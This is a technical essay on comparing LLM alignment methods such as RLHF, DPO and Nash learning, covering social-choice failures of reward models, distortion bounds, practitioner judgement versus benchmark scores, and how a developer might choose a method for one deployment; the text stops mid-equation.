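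Suppose 60% of users rank three answers X, Y, Z and the other 40% rank them Y, Z, X. X beats each of the others by 60% to 40%, so its average win rate is 60%. Y gets 40% against X but 100% against Z, for an average of 70%. The reward model therefore prefers Y, although most users prefer X to both alternatives. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of the Borda count. Without Z in the data, X would win, so the order of X and Y depends on Z, which violates Arrow's independence condition.

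Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that it also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% claimed to prefer Z to Y, Y's average would fall to 40% and X would win.

Comparisons also don't record how strongly a person prefers one answer to another. In an example from the same paper, a company trains an assistant for college applicants on feedback from its customers. Most of them are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. Most users benefit slightly, but poorer users lose information they need to afford college.

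The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs of answers chosen uniformly at random, and a reward model flexible enough to give every answer its own reward. Real reward models generalise between similar answers, so the Borda count approximates how they combine mixed preferences.

### The worst-case loss of average welfare

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, used this link with voting to rank alignment methods. They assume that each user assigns every answer a utility between 0 and 1, and that the goal is the highest average utility. The distortion of a method is

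$$\max\;\frac{\text{best achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility under the method}}$$

where the maximum is over all populations of users, starting models and limits on drift. The best achievable average has to respect the same drift limit as the method. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that in the worst case users get half of what they could have had.

They compare RLHF and DPO with Nash learning from human feedback, which uses comparisons between answers without fitting a reward to each one. Nash learning looks for a model whose answers no other permitted model can beat on average across users. In the example with X, Y and Z, it would choose X.

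Each user compares answers according to a personal Bradley–Terry model, which multiplies the difference in utility by a number $\beta$. This is not DPO's $\beta$. It measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

$$D=\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

even with unlimited data. Nash learning achieves exactly this bound, with or without a drift limit. RLHF without a drift limit is guaranteed to stay below $D^2$, but its distortion is at least about $\beta$ when $\beta$ is large, roughly twice that of Nash learning. With a drift limit, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$. DPO has the same bounds as RLHF, because under these assumptions both arrive at the same model.

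| $\beta$ | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Nash learning, and the limit for any method | Upper bound for RLHF without a drift limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The bounds get worse as people choose more reliably, because occasional mistakes show how much people care about the difference between two answers. People make more mistakes when they care less, so someone who always picks the better answer reveals nothing about how much better it is.

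A population similar to the one in the proof shows why no method can avoid the loss. With $\beta=5$, let 20% of users value answer X at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the other 80% value X at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. X then wins almost half of its comparisons, as does every other answer, so the data looks as if nobody has a preference. Yet X has an average utility of 0.2, and each other answer has 0.08. A method that uses only the comparisons can do no better than choosing at random, and with many answers it will almost always miss X.

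The exponential result for RLHF requires a more specific situation, in which one answer dominates the comparison data but the starting model almost never gives it. The reward model then fits comparisons involving the dominant answer at the expense of the rare comparison between the other two. The drift limit keeps the trained model from switching to the dominant answer, so training can only shift it between the two answers that the reward model ranked inaccurately. Developers who collect comparisons of their own model's answers avoid this mismatch, although Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can perform in that case.

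A worst-case ranking doesn't predict which method will do better for a given set of users. In the example with X, Y and Z, the 60% might value X at 1 and Y at 0.9, while the 40% value Y at 1 and X at 0. RLHF, which has the worse guarantee, chooses Y, which then has an average utility of 0.94. Nash learning chooses X, which averages only 0.60. The theory also assumes unlimited data and perfect training, so it can't be used to rank DPO against PPO or to account for a badly tuned run.

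The bounds imply that RLHF and DPO are riskier when users disagree strongly and the comparisons are between a different model's answers. Switching to a new loss can't remove the limit, because it applies to every method that gets one comparison per user. Asking people how much they prefer an answer, as PRISM did with a sliding scale, might help, although two people's scores of 80 may not mean the same thing.

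The result also applies to rankings of finished models. Chatbot Arena fits the same Bradley–Terry model to votes from people with different needs, so its top-ranked model could in principle be much less useful to the average user than a lower-ranked one.

### Shared and personalised training

All of these methods produce one model for everyone. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) asked how much users gain when the answer can depend on the groups they belong to. Their method, GLHF, extends the guarantee of Nash learning to every group in a list, even if the groups overlap.

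They tested it on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people and on ratings of six answers to the question of why the sky is blue. In the second case a language model supplied the ratings while playing sixteen different characters. The algorithms saw one simulated comparison per person, and the team used other people's ratings to calculate how far each group fell short of the best single policy for that group. These are the average results for the worst-off group, where lower is better:

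| Training | Coffee | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| None (random choice) | 1.12 | 1.74 |

Using groups helped in both tests. The first two rows use the same algorithm, so most of the gain must come from the groups themselves. The coffee results also show the problem from the invented example in real data. Both shared methods raised average welfare above that of a random choice but left several groups worse off. Shared training therefore ranks above no training on average welfare but below it on the welfare of the worst-off group. In the other test, shared training ranks higher for the worst-off group too, partly because a random choice gave a factually wrong answer a third of the time.

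Brodkey and colleagues deliberately included some groups whose tastes differed from the average, which gives personalised training more room to help. They also chose among a few fixed options rather than training a language model. Their theory does not guarantee any improvement over shared training if people's preferences are unrelated to their group. The error for a group also depends on how many of its members supplied comparisons, so a developer needs 25 times as many comparisons in total to learn as much about a group that makes up 4% of users as about the whole population.

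The evidence for personalising reward models is weaker for real preferences about text. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) divides 21 raters into two clusters and trains a reward model for each. These models predicted 53.2% and 52.7% of choices correctly, compared with 52.1% for one shared model. The three results are close, and none is much better than guessing. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) finds that general reward models are poor at predicting individual users' preferences and that a larger model doesn't reliably help. In one model family, the 7-billion-parameter version beat the 20-billion-parameter version on all three reported scores. Shared reward models could clearly be improved, but dividing users into groups may not be enough to do it.

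### Requirements that should not vary with users

One objection is that some behaviour shouldn't depend on what users prefer. A model shouldn't help someone plan an attack, even if doing so would satisfy them. Kirk and colleagues raise a similar point when they ask whether there are limits to legitimate feedback. People may want something that harms them, such as a chatbot that pretends to be human, or something that harms others.

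PRISM also shows why ratings are a bad way to enforce such limits. Refusals lowered a model's score, so a ranking based on users' ratings would penalise a method for refusing even when it should. Reward models can undervalue refusals too. Anthropic's public preference data combines comparisons that reward helpfulness with others that reward avoiding harm. By the Borda result, a reward model trained on both treats them like two blocs of voters, so a sufficiently helpful answer to a dangerous request can outscore a refusal. Siththaranjan and colleagues had their reward model estimate a range of scores for each answer and penalised answers with a wide range. The reward model then became much less likely to prefer harmful answers to requests designed to get around a model's safeguards.

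It therefore makes sense to apply the same minimum safety standard to all users before comparing methods by user group. This removes some reversals in the ranking, but people will not always agree on where to set that standard. Few would defend helping with an attack, but Diaconescu and colleagues note that people from different communities judge the same language differently.

Alignment methods need testing with different users even when everyone accepts the standard. People make the same harmful request in different languages and wording, and a model trained with one method may refuse reliably in English but not in Hindi. Methods may therefore rank differently for different users on the same requirement.

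## Weighing practitioners' judgement against measured results

A developer may have tested several methods on the right base model, tasks and users, and still hear from an experienced colleague, perhaps an engineer who has trained many models or a nurse who will have to work with this one, that the top-scoring method is the wrong choice. Anyone can repeat a standard test, and every method faces the same questions, but the score misses failures that the test's designers didn't anticipate. A practitioner who reads the answers can notice such failures and knows what the local work requires. However, they may also judge the same answer differently on two days, favour a method they have spent months on, or generalise from the few answers they happened to read.

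### What practitioners notice

An early example comes from Ivison and colleagues' comparison, in which PPO scored slightly higher than DPO. Nathan Lambert, who worked on that study, wrote in the 2024 *RLHF roundup* in his newsletter, Interconnects, that the PPO models scored highly on length-controlled AlpacaEval but were still "extremely yappy and a little unhinged", like models of earlier generations. Because that score is corrected for length, a model can be far too wordy and still do well. Lambert gives no examples or counts, and he doesn't say whether the DPO models behaved any better. His remark is a reason to distrust the score, but it isn't evidence that DPO was the better method.

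*Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), by van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, contains more cases like this, drawn from interviews in early 2025 with 19 practitioners who build products. One worked on a system that writes up conversations between doctors and patients. A single wrong word can reverse the meaning of a report, but it would hardly change a score based on the share of correct words. Another team had a group of users try a training chatbot, and a young Black woman found it patronising, which nobody on the team had noticed. Developers can also see faults where users see none. In one company's tests, the technical staff classed a strange response as a bug, while the user was delighted with it.

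Fifteen of the 19 practitioners worked with domain experts, and twelve began with "vibe checks", trying out the model informally to see how the answers felt. Some looked at public leaderboards to shorten the list of candidates, but none ran a large benchmark suite on their product, and one called such benchmarks "bordering on useless". Most of the 19 use finished models through a paid service. They were choosing models and prompts rather than alignment methods, but they faced the same problem of relating a score to a particular use.

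*More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study based on 19 interviews, suggests how practitioners combine benchmark scores with judgement. A low score could stop a model from being deployed, but a high one did not guarantee deployment. This makes sense if the benchmark covers only some of what the product needs.

People who can't interpret a score may also rely on it too much. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026) reports interviews with 18 people at the City of Amsterdam, who struggled to connect leaderboard scores to their own use. They said raw scores would incline them to pick the top model, even if another would work equally well in practice and fit the city's values better.

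Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all of them technical, and 86% had come across a model that felt very different from what its benchmark scores suggested. The team then tried to automate informal testing. They invented four programmers, from a beginner to an advanced developer, and had language models judge pairs of answers from each one's point of view. These are the shares of comparisons that GPT-5.1 won against the smaller GPT-OSS-20B on coding problems:

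| Wording of the problem | Beginner | Intermediate | Researcher | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3% | 1% | 8% | 91% |
| Neutral rewording | 6% | 2% | 10% | 93% |
| Rewritten to suit the programmer | 77% | 55% | 43% | 58% |

In the first row the problems are identical, so the change from 3% to 91% comes from the criteria used to judge the answers. GPT-5.1 tended to give a short solution, while GPT-OSS-20B explained more, like a tutor. A standard test has to use one set of criteria, and here that choice alone would determine which model ranks higher.

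However, the team wrote the four profiles, including what each programmer values, so they partly built these differences in. The evidence from the rewritten problems is weaker still, because the judges agreed too little with human raters to confirm the results.

### Criteria that change as people read

The best argument for judgement may be that people often can't say what they want from a model until they have seen some of its answers. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners use EvalGen, a tool that helps people write automatic checks for a model's output. The model's task was to extract the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. Participants marked its answers as good or bad, and EvalGen looked for checks that agreed with their marks.

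Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad answer, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them at first failed any answer with an entity that wasn't a proper noun, then later decided it was enough if most of the entities were. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift and conclude that nobody can fully settle the criteria before people have judged some outputs, which is a serious problem for any test written in advance.

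It is also a problem for the people who judge. Moving from "all" to "most" might mean that the two participants had worked out what the task really needed. They might equally have lowered their standard to what the model could manage. In a comparison of two methods, such a change can decide the result. Suppose every answer contains five entities, and that each entity is independently a proper noun 95% of the time with method A and 90% of the time with method B. These are the shares of answers that pass:

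| | All five must be proper nouns | At least three must be |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 77% | 99.9% |
| Method B | 59% | 99% |

A leads B by 18 points under the strict rule and nearly ties with it under the loose one. If someone grades A's answers strictly, then relaxes the rule before grading B's, B appears to win by 99% to 77% even though it is the worse method.

### The case for fixed rules

Psychologists have compared expert judgement with fixed rules since the mid-twentieth century. William Grove, David Zald and colleagues collected 136 such studies for *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), a meta-analysis of predictions about human health and behaviour. In clinical prediction, a person weighs the information in their head, while in mechanical prediction a formula or table combines it the same way every time.

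The mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, while the clinical predictions were substantially better in only 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. The mechanical predictions were still more accurate when the judges had more experience, and the judges did worse relative to them when they had interview information.

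Grove and colleagues' result is strong evidence against using a table of scores to decide by feel which method is best overall. But the formulas in these studies combined information that people had chosen to collect, and the researchers could check the predictions against a known outcome. A developer who averages five benchmarks has chosen the benchmarks and weights by judgement, and often has no known outcome to check the average against. The result supports combining measurements by a fixed rule, but it doesn't show that the developer has measured the right things.

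Informal claims about alignment methods are also hard to check. Lambert wrote that people in industry had told him privately that PPO could beat DPO by "well more than 5% on average". Ivison and colleagues measured PPO's average lead over DPO at 0.7 points. Lambert's sources may well have had better data or larger models, but, as Interconnects points out, people in such conversations don't say which tests the average covers.

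### The METR trials

People can misjudge even their own work by a wide margin. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen software developers listed 246 real tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI tools.

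Before the tasks, the developers expected AI tools to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed the tools had saved them 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Outside experts had also wrongly predicted savings, with economists expecting 39% and machine learning specialists 38%.

The developers were experienced and had worked both with and without AI, but none did the same task both ways. Similarly, someone who deploys a model trained with DPO doesn't see how a PPO version would have done with the same users. The developers also reported the trial's times themselves, task by task, and combining those reports with a formula gave a very different answer from their overall impression.

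The trial used tools from early 2025, and METR had difficulty updating it. In February, METR (2026) reported results for 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial were 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. Newly recruited developers were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. Both intervals include zero effect.

METR calls this very weak evidence for the size of the change. Some developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks for the same reason. The experiment therefore missed the people and tasks that AI would help most. METR judged, partly from conversations with participants, that the true speed-up was probably larger. Practitioners had been wrong about the size of an effect in 2025, but a year later they could explain why the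 measurement was unreliable.

Self-reports remain hard to interpret. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in the spring. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, and median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating. METR's own staff, many of whom knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. The survey shows how large an error people can make when they estimate a difference without a direct comparison, though it didn't directly concern alignment methods.

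### When to trust expert intuition

Some experts have reliable intuitions. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied the skill of people such as firefighters, agreed on two conditions for this. The situation must be regular enough that the available cues predict what will happen, and the person must have had a long time to learn those cues, with quick and clear feedback. Confidence isn't evidence that an intuition is reliable, because people can feel just as sure when neither condition holds.

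Choosing an alignment method only partly meets the first condition. Siu and colleagues found some regularity, since the best steering method often stayed the same across sizes of one model family. But it varied between families, and SFT and DPO swapped ranks between two sizes of Qwen. An engineer's experience with one base model may therefore be a poor guide to which method will work best on another.

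Whether the second condition holds depends on what exactly the person is judging. Here is a rough assessment:

| Judgement | Speed of feedback | Clarity of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Is this training run failing? | Minutes to hours | Usually clear |
| Will A score higher than B on this test? | Hours to days | Clear only with enough seeds and prompts |
| Is this answer wrong for my patients or customers? | Varies with the work | Often clear to someone in the field |
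| Will A serve users better than B after release? | Weeks to months | Rarely clear, because users see only one of them |

An engineer can learn to recognise a failing run, and a clinician can learn to recognise a dangerous answer, but neither has had much chance to learn which alignment method will work best after release. Kahneman and Klein note that professionals are often skilled at some of their tasks and not at others, without knowing which are which.

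The interviews confirm that feedback on whole products is unclear. Seventeen of the 19 people van der Maden and colleagues interviewed had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements. A bad score might come from the model, the prompt, the search system that supplies documents, or a combination. If people can't tell which part caused a failure, they can't learn much about the alignment method from it.

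Practitioners also make too few decisions to learn from. By the same formula as for win rates, it takes about 50 choices with known outcomes to distinguish someone who picks the better of two methods 70% of the time from someone who is guessing. At four such choices a year, that would take more than twelve years, and the methods would have changed long before then.

People can even learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a doctor who was known for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He examined their tongues by touch without washing his hands, so he was spreading the disease himself. Similarly, a developer who believes in an alignment method is likely to spend more time tuning it, and if it then outperforms the others, the belief looks justified even though the extra tuning may explain the result.

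Quick tests make learning easier, but the 28 human researchers in Chen and colleagues' comparison could not try out their ideas, so their results are weak evidence of how good their judgement might become with feedback.

### Setting criteria before seeing the scores

Practitioners are most useful for deciding what to measure and what level is acceptable. They should decide this after reading some answers, because people's criteria change as they read (criteria drift), but before they know how each method scored.

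A pilot round can satisfy both requirements. The developer mixes answers from all the methods, hides where they came from, and asks the practitioners to grade them and write down what makes an answer bad. One participant in EvalGen's trial thought everyone should have to look at 20 examples before choosing criteria. The group then finalizes the criteria, and the developer tests the methods on new prompts. If an unexpected failure turns up later, the group can add a criterion, but someone then has to regrade every method's answers under it.

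Each criterion needs its own failure threshold. Another participant in Shankar and colleagues' study distinguished criteria that an answer "must absolutely pass" from ones it could sometimes fail. For a medical assistant, the acceptable failure rate might be close to zero for wrong doses and one in ten for overlong answers.

It also helps to write down what will happen if a method misses the threshold, because even an accurate score can't influence a decision if nobody is prepared to act on it. One of the people van der Maden and colleagues interviewed had agreed with her coworkers on a score for groundedness, which is whether an answer is supported by the documents the system found. They chose it mainly because it was the measure they objected to least. When she asked whether they would withdraw the product if the score was bad, nobody answered.

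### Blind comparison and agreement between raters

When practitioners compare the final answers, they should not know which method produced each one. The developer can put the two answers in random order and remove obvious marks such as a model's name. This never hides everything, since a rater who knows that models trained with DPO tend to give long answers may guess which answer came from the DPO model. People who trained one of the models should therefore not be the only raters.

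Itzhak and colleagues' human raters needed about an hour for 12 comparisons, even though the team had picked easier ones. At that rate, the 200 comparisons needed to detect a true win rate of 60% would take about 17 hours, and the 780 needed for 55% would take 65 hours. Many teams can spare 17 hours but not 65, so practitioners can usually confirm only large differences.

At least two people should judge some of the same pairs independently. The share of pairs on which they agree can be misleading, because two raters who nearly always prefer the same method will agree often by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

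$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two raters each prefer method A on 90% of prompts and agree on 88% of them. If they chose independently, they would agree on $0.9^2+0.1^2$, or 82%. Kappa is then $(0.88-0.82)/(1-0.82)$, or about 0.33. So the raters agree that A is better overall, but they agree much less about which prompts are exceptions.

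Agreement may be low because the criterion is vague. In EvalGen's trial, the participants all wanted a rule against hashtags, but one meant that the model should ignore "#Nike" altogether and another that it should return "Nike" without the symbol. Discussing the criterion can resolve this. The raters may also be careless, which the developer can check by showing each of them a few pairs twice. If every rater is consistent and they still disagree after that discussion, they probably want different things. Averaging their votes would then hide the kind of split between user groups that can reverse a ranking.

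Forecasters can agree closely and still be wrong. In METR's first trial, the economists' and machine learning specialists' forecasts differed by only one percentage point, and both groups were wrong even about the direction of the effect.

### Overriding a score

Practitioners are sometimes right to reject the method with the best score. Paul Meehl, a psychologist who did much to show the advantages of formulas, gave the well-known example of a formula that predicts a man will go to the cinema this evening. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. Overriding the formula is justified here because the injury is certain, clearly matters, and is missing from the formula.

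Most objections to a score are less clear-cut. A practitioner who wants to override a score can be asked to write down the fault, how many answers they read, how many had the fault, and whether the other methods have it too. Suppose someone reads 20 answers from each of two methods and finds three bad ones, all from method A. If three faults fall at random among 40 answers, all three come from the same method about 23% of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence against A, and it makes sense to read more answers before rejecting it, unless the fault is so serious that one case is enough.

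A written reason also lets the team find out later whether the override was correct. For example, a team could easily turn Lambert's complaint about talkative models into a count and apply it to the DPO models as well. If the same reason keeps coming up, it should become a criterion in the next test. Only six of the people van der Maden and colleagues interviewed described documenting and sharing how they evaluate. One kept a record of why her team had chosen each measure, so they wouldn't have to start again every time.

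### Learning a benchmark's weights from preferences

A developer could try to infer weights from the models practitioners prefer instead of asking practitioners for them. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) proposes BenchAlign, which infers a weight for each benchmark question in this way. BenchAlign ranks finished models, not alignment methods.

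The starting point is a table that shows which questions each model answered correctly. Let $x_{im}$ be 1 if model $i$ got question $m$ right and 0 if not. BenchAlign gives each question a weight $w_m$, and the model's score is

$$s_i=\sum_m w_m\,x_{im}$$

An ordinary benchmark gives every question the same weight. BenchAlign instead looks at every pair of models where the preferences put $i$ above $j$, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

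$$\log\bigl(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}\bigr)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry loss again, applied to whole models instead of single answers. Suppose model A gets the first two of three questions right, model B gets only the third right, and people prefer B. If each question has a weight of 1, A leads 2 to 1 and the loss is 1.31. If training changes the weights to 0.5, 0.5 and 2, B leads 2 to 1 and the loss falls to 0.31. The developer can then use these weights to score a new model that nobody has compared with the others.

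Gutierrez and colleagues used the results of 4,364 models on 21,065 questions from five benchmarks. In one experiment they learned the weights from models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and predicted the order of the larger ones. These are the percentages of pairs they put in the right order, where guessing would give 50%:

| Way of ranking | Helpfulness, first reward model | Helpfulness, second reward model | Honesty | Verbosity |
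|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions weighted equally | 60.5 | 47.7 | 61.8 | 54.1 |
| Best single task out of 52 | 67.8 | 60.6 | 69.2 | 59.4 |
| BenchAlign | 76.5 | 63.7 | 77.3 | 57.3 |

For helpfulness and honesty, BenchAlign is clearly better than the plain average. The best single task also does surprisingly well, and it beats BenchAlign on verbosity. For models above 70 billion parameters, BenchAlign's verbosity ranking was no better than guessing, at 48.2%. The team concludes that the method works only if the benchmark is already somewhat related to the preferences.

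The preferences in these experiments came from reward models rather than directly from practitioners or anyone else. The reward models scored each language model's answers to IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, and the average scores set the "preferred" order. The team describes two sources of training data for the reward models, one with human ratings of helpfulness and one with ratings by GPT-4. The first two columns of the table are both meant to represent helpfulness, yet the plain benchmark average predicts one order moderately well and the other not at all. A developer who used a single reward model in place of practitioners' judgement would take a considerable risk.

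The learned weights can also be negative, so a correct answer to some questions can lower a model's score. The team allows negative weights because they improve the predictions, but they would be hard to justify to a practitioner and would reward developers for making their models fail those questions.

With real practitioners, the main obstacle would be the time required. BenchAlign needed about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions to work well when the team added data without knowing which models were informative. Sorting 1,000 models takes at least 8,500 comparisons, even if nobody makes a mistake. At 12 comparisons an hour, that is about 700 hours, with only one prompt per comparison. In some cases 20 models were enough, but the team found those groups by trying many and checking which worked best on the larger models, and could not find a way to pick them in advance. A developer with five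 candidate methods has only ten pairs to compare, so showing practitioners the answers from those methods directly is simpler.

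## Choosing a method for one deployment

There is plenty of published advice on choosing a method, but it conflicts. Even developers who know what they want from a model may not be able to rely on it instead of testing.

### Recommendations and the contexts behind them

Here are five recommendations and the results they rest on:

| Recommendation | Source | Base models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
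| SimPO by default | Raheja and Pochhi | Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B | Mostly chat tests |
| SFT up to 1.5 billion parameters | Li | Qwen 2.5, 0.5B and 1.5B | School mathematics |
| Plain DPO rather than its variants | Li | Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | School mathematics |
| SimPO from 7 billion parameters, with LoRA | Li | Qwen 2.5, 7B | School mathematics |
| DPO, IPO, GRPO, REINFORCE or best-of-N | Spangher and colleagues | Gemma, 2B | Summaries and dialogue |

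The conflict is sharpest at 1.5 billion parameters. A developer who followed Raheja and Pochhi's default would use SimPO, which came last among the offline methods Li tested at that size, 16 points behind SFT. Li used unsuitable settings for SimPO, which may explain some of that gap.

Raheja and Pochhi draw on more than 50 papers, but the figures in their summary that favour SimPO come from chat tests. On GSM8K, the scores they list for PPO, DPO and the DPO variants range from 72.8% to 74.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. On Gemma-2-9B, they compare SimPO only with WPO, a weighted form of preference training. WPO beats SimPO on all three chat tests, but they do not include it in their advice.

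They also list exceptions to the default. They recommend PPO to developers whose preference data covers few kinds of answer and who can pay four to eight times the cost of SFT. They recommend DPO to developers who have varied, high-quality data and a reference model that suits their field. These exceptions don't fully match their theory. According to the coverage theorem they restate, both DPO and IPO need broad data, but in their guide they mark DPO as unsuitable for limited data and IPO as suitable. The guide also has a row for developers who have only good-or-bad labels, but no column for KTO, the method designed for such labels.

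Li's advice to use plain DPO is based on a comparison of the 20 losses only at 1.5 billion parameters. Li recommends SimPO, itself a DPO variant, only for larger models, so the two recommendations don't conflict. Even for larger models, SimPO's lead depends on how strictly the test checks the answer format. Li also suggests the online method SGRPO for tasks with a strict format, as long as the model can already solve some of the problems. At 0.5 billion parameters, SGRPO used 46 times as much compute as the best offline methods and did slightly worse. At 1.5 billion, it came first but took about six times as long as SFT.

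Spangher and colleagues' group includes only the online version of DPO, so their advice doesn't cover ordinary DPO.

Much of the conflict, then, comes from leaving out the context. Where the contexts overlap, the methods may perform equally well, as DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO did on an 8-billion-parameter model after Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned them in similar ways. Li's best-supported recommendation is that developers test at the model size they will deploy, and those who do have little need for the other recommendations.

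### Mapping contexts to methods

In 1976 the computer scientist John Rice described a general version of this situation, which he called the algorithm selection problem. If no algorithm is best on every problem, one can look for a rule that picks an algorithm from measurable features of the problem. For alignment methods, let $f(c)$ be the features of context $c$, such as the model's size and the kind of feedback available. As before, $S(m,c)$ is the score of method $m$ in that context. A selector $s$ takes the features and returns a method, and the aim is to find the selector with the highest average score over $n$ contexts that researchers have already tested:

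$$\hat s=\arg\max_s\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}S\bigl(s(f(c_i)),\,c_i\bigr)$$

A selector is worth having only if it does better on new contexts than always using the method with the best average. The contexts must be new because a flexible enough rule can be fitted to pick the winner in every old one.

The available feedback is the best-supported candidate feature for such a map, because it often rules methods out. Model size has direct support from Li's experiments, where the ranking of SFT and DPO reversed with size, but only for one model family and one task. Support for data coverage is mostly theoretical. Computing power matters because online methods need several times as much of it, and because Khatri and colleagues found that some methods fall behind as the compute budget grows.

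How often the model already succeeds also helps in choosing a method, especially when considering GRPO. A developer can check this cheaply before paying for training by sampling eight answers to each of 100 prompts and counting the prompts that get both good and bad answers.

A reliable map of which method works best in which context would need far more contexts than anyone has tested. Three kinds of feedback, three model sizes, two levels of data coverage and two budgets make 36 combinations. Testing each combination in five separate contexts, to check that results repeat, would require 180 contexts. Running four methods in each context, with five seeds per method, would then take 3,600 training runs. About 70 contexts would be enough if each feature shifts the gap between two methods by a fixed amount, whatever the other features are. That assumption may well be wrong, but it leaves only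 seven numbers to estimate for each pair of methods, and the common rule of thumb is ten cases per number.

Testing the finished map requires still more contexts. About 20 new contexts are needed to distinguish a map that picks the better of two methods 80% of the time from a coin toss. If always using the same method is already right 60% of the time, about 40 are needed to show that the map does better. Li's main comparison covers four model sizes on one task, and Spangher and colleagues' covers two tasks on one model.

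Finding 180 different contexts, each with its own data, users and trustworthy test, would be much harder than paying for the computing. Li estimates that about 240 runs cost $705, so 3,600 similar runs would cost around $10,600. For now, a developer can use the features to rule out some methods but has to test the rest.

### A procedure for one deployment

Suppose a health insurer wants a 7-billion-parameter model to answer its members' questions. Its staff have compared 6,000 pairs of draft answers, and it can rent a few GPUs.

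The insurer first writes down its constraints and the thresholds every method must meet, using criteria its own experts set after reading some answers. This step fails if someone relaxes a threshold after seeing the scores. One threshold might be that at most 2% of answers misstate what a policy covers. The threshold also determines how many prompts the test needs. If a method makes no such mistake on $n$ prompts, its true error rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. A perfect result on 50 prompts is compatible with an error rate of 6%, and supporting a 2% limit takes a perfect result on 150.

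The next step is to shortlist two to four methods. No program can check the insurer's answers, which rules out GRPO with automatic checking, and PPO is too expensive. That leaves SFT on the preferred answers, DPO and SimPO. The untrained model with a few worked examples in its prompt is a cheap baseline. One sign of a bad shortlist is having to drop a method halfway through for a reason that was obvious at the start, such as the number of GPUs it needs.

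The insurer then gives each method the same tuning effort. It might try nine settings for each of the three trained methods, pick each method's best setting on a separate set of prompts, and repeat it with five new seeds, which makes 42 training runs. The baseline also gets nine attempts, with different examples in the prompt. From Li's figures, a SimPO run at this size with LoRA takes about 5.5 GPU-hours at $3 an hour, so all 42 runs would cost about $700 if the insurer's data is of similar size. The tuning has gone wrong if a method does best at the edge of the range of settings, or if different seeds give exactly the same score.

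The test itself uses the full-size model, questions from real members, and raters who resemble the service's future users. If none of the trained models beats the untrained one, either the training did nothing or the test doesn't measure what the training changed. Reading 20 answers from each model will usually show which.

An organization needs to choose its decision rule before it sees the scores. For example, the insurer could drop every method that misses the 2% limit and rank the rest by the share of questions they resolve without staff. It could treat gaps of less than 3 points as ties and choose the cheapest of the tied methods. If colleagues propose a new metric after seeing the results, they have abandoned the rule.

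A new base model can change the ranking, so the insurer needs to repeat the comparison when it switches. It can test only the winner, the runner-up and the baseline, unless the new model differs greatly in size or comes from another family. If the error rate in daily use moves outside the range measured in the test, the comparison is out of date even if the base model hasn't changed.

### Deciding under uncertainty

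Sometimes the developer doesn't know what the context will be. The insurer has never offered a chat service, so it can't tell whether members will mostly ask routine questions or mostly bring disputes. Suppose that only methods A and B are left, and that these are the percentages of questions they resolve:

| | Mostly routine questions | Mostly disputes | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 80 | 50 | 16 |
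| Method B | 70 | 66 | 10 |

Regret is how far a method falls short of the best available one in the same context. B's regret is 10 with routine questions and zero with disputes, while A's is zero with routine questions and 16 with disputes. The minimax regret rule is to choose the method whose largest regret is smallest, which here is B.

If the insurer can estimate the probability $p$ of mostly routine questions, it can compare expected scores instead. A's is $80p+50(1-p)$ and B's is $70p+66(1-p)$. A's is higher when

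$$10p>16(1-p)$$

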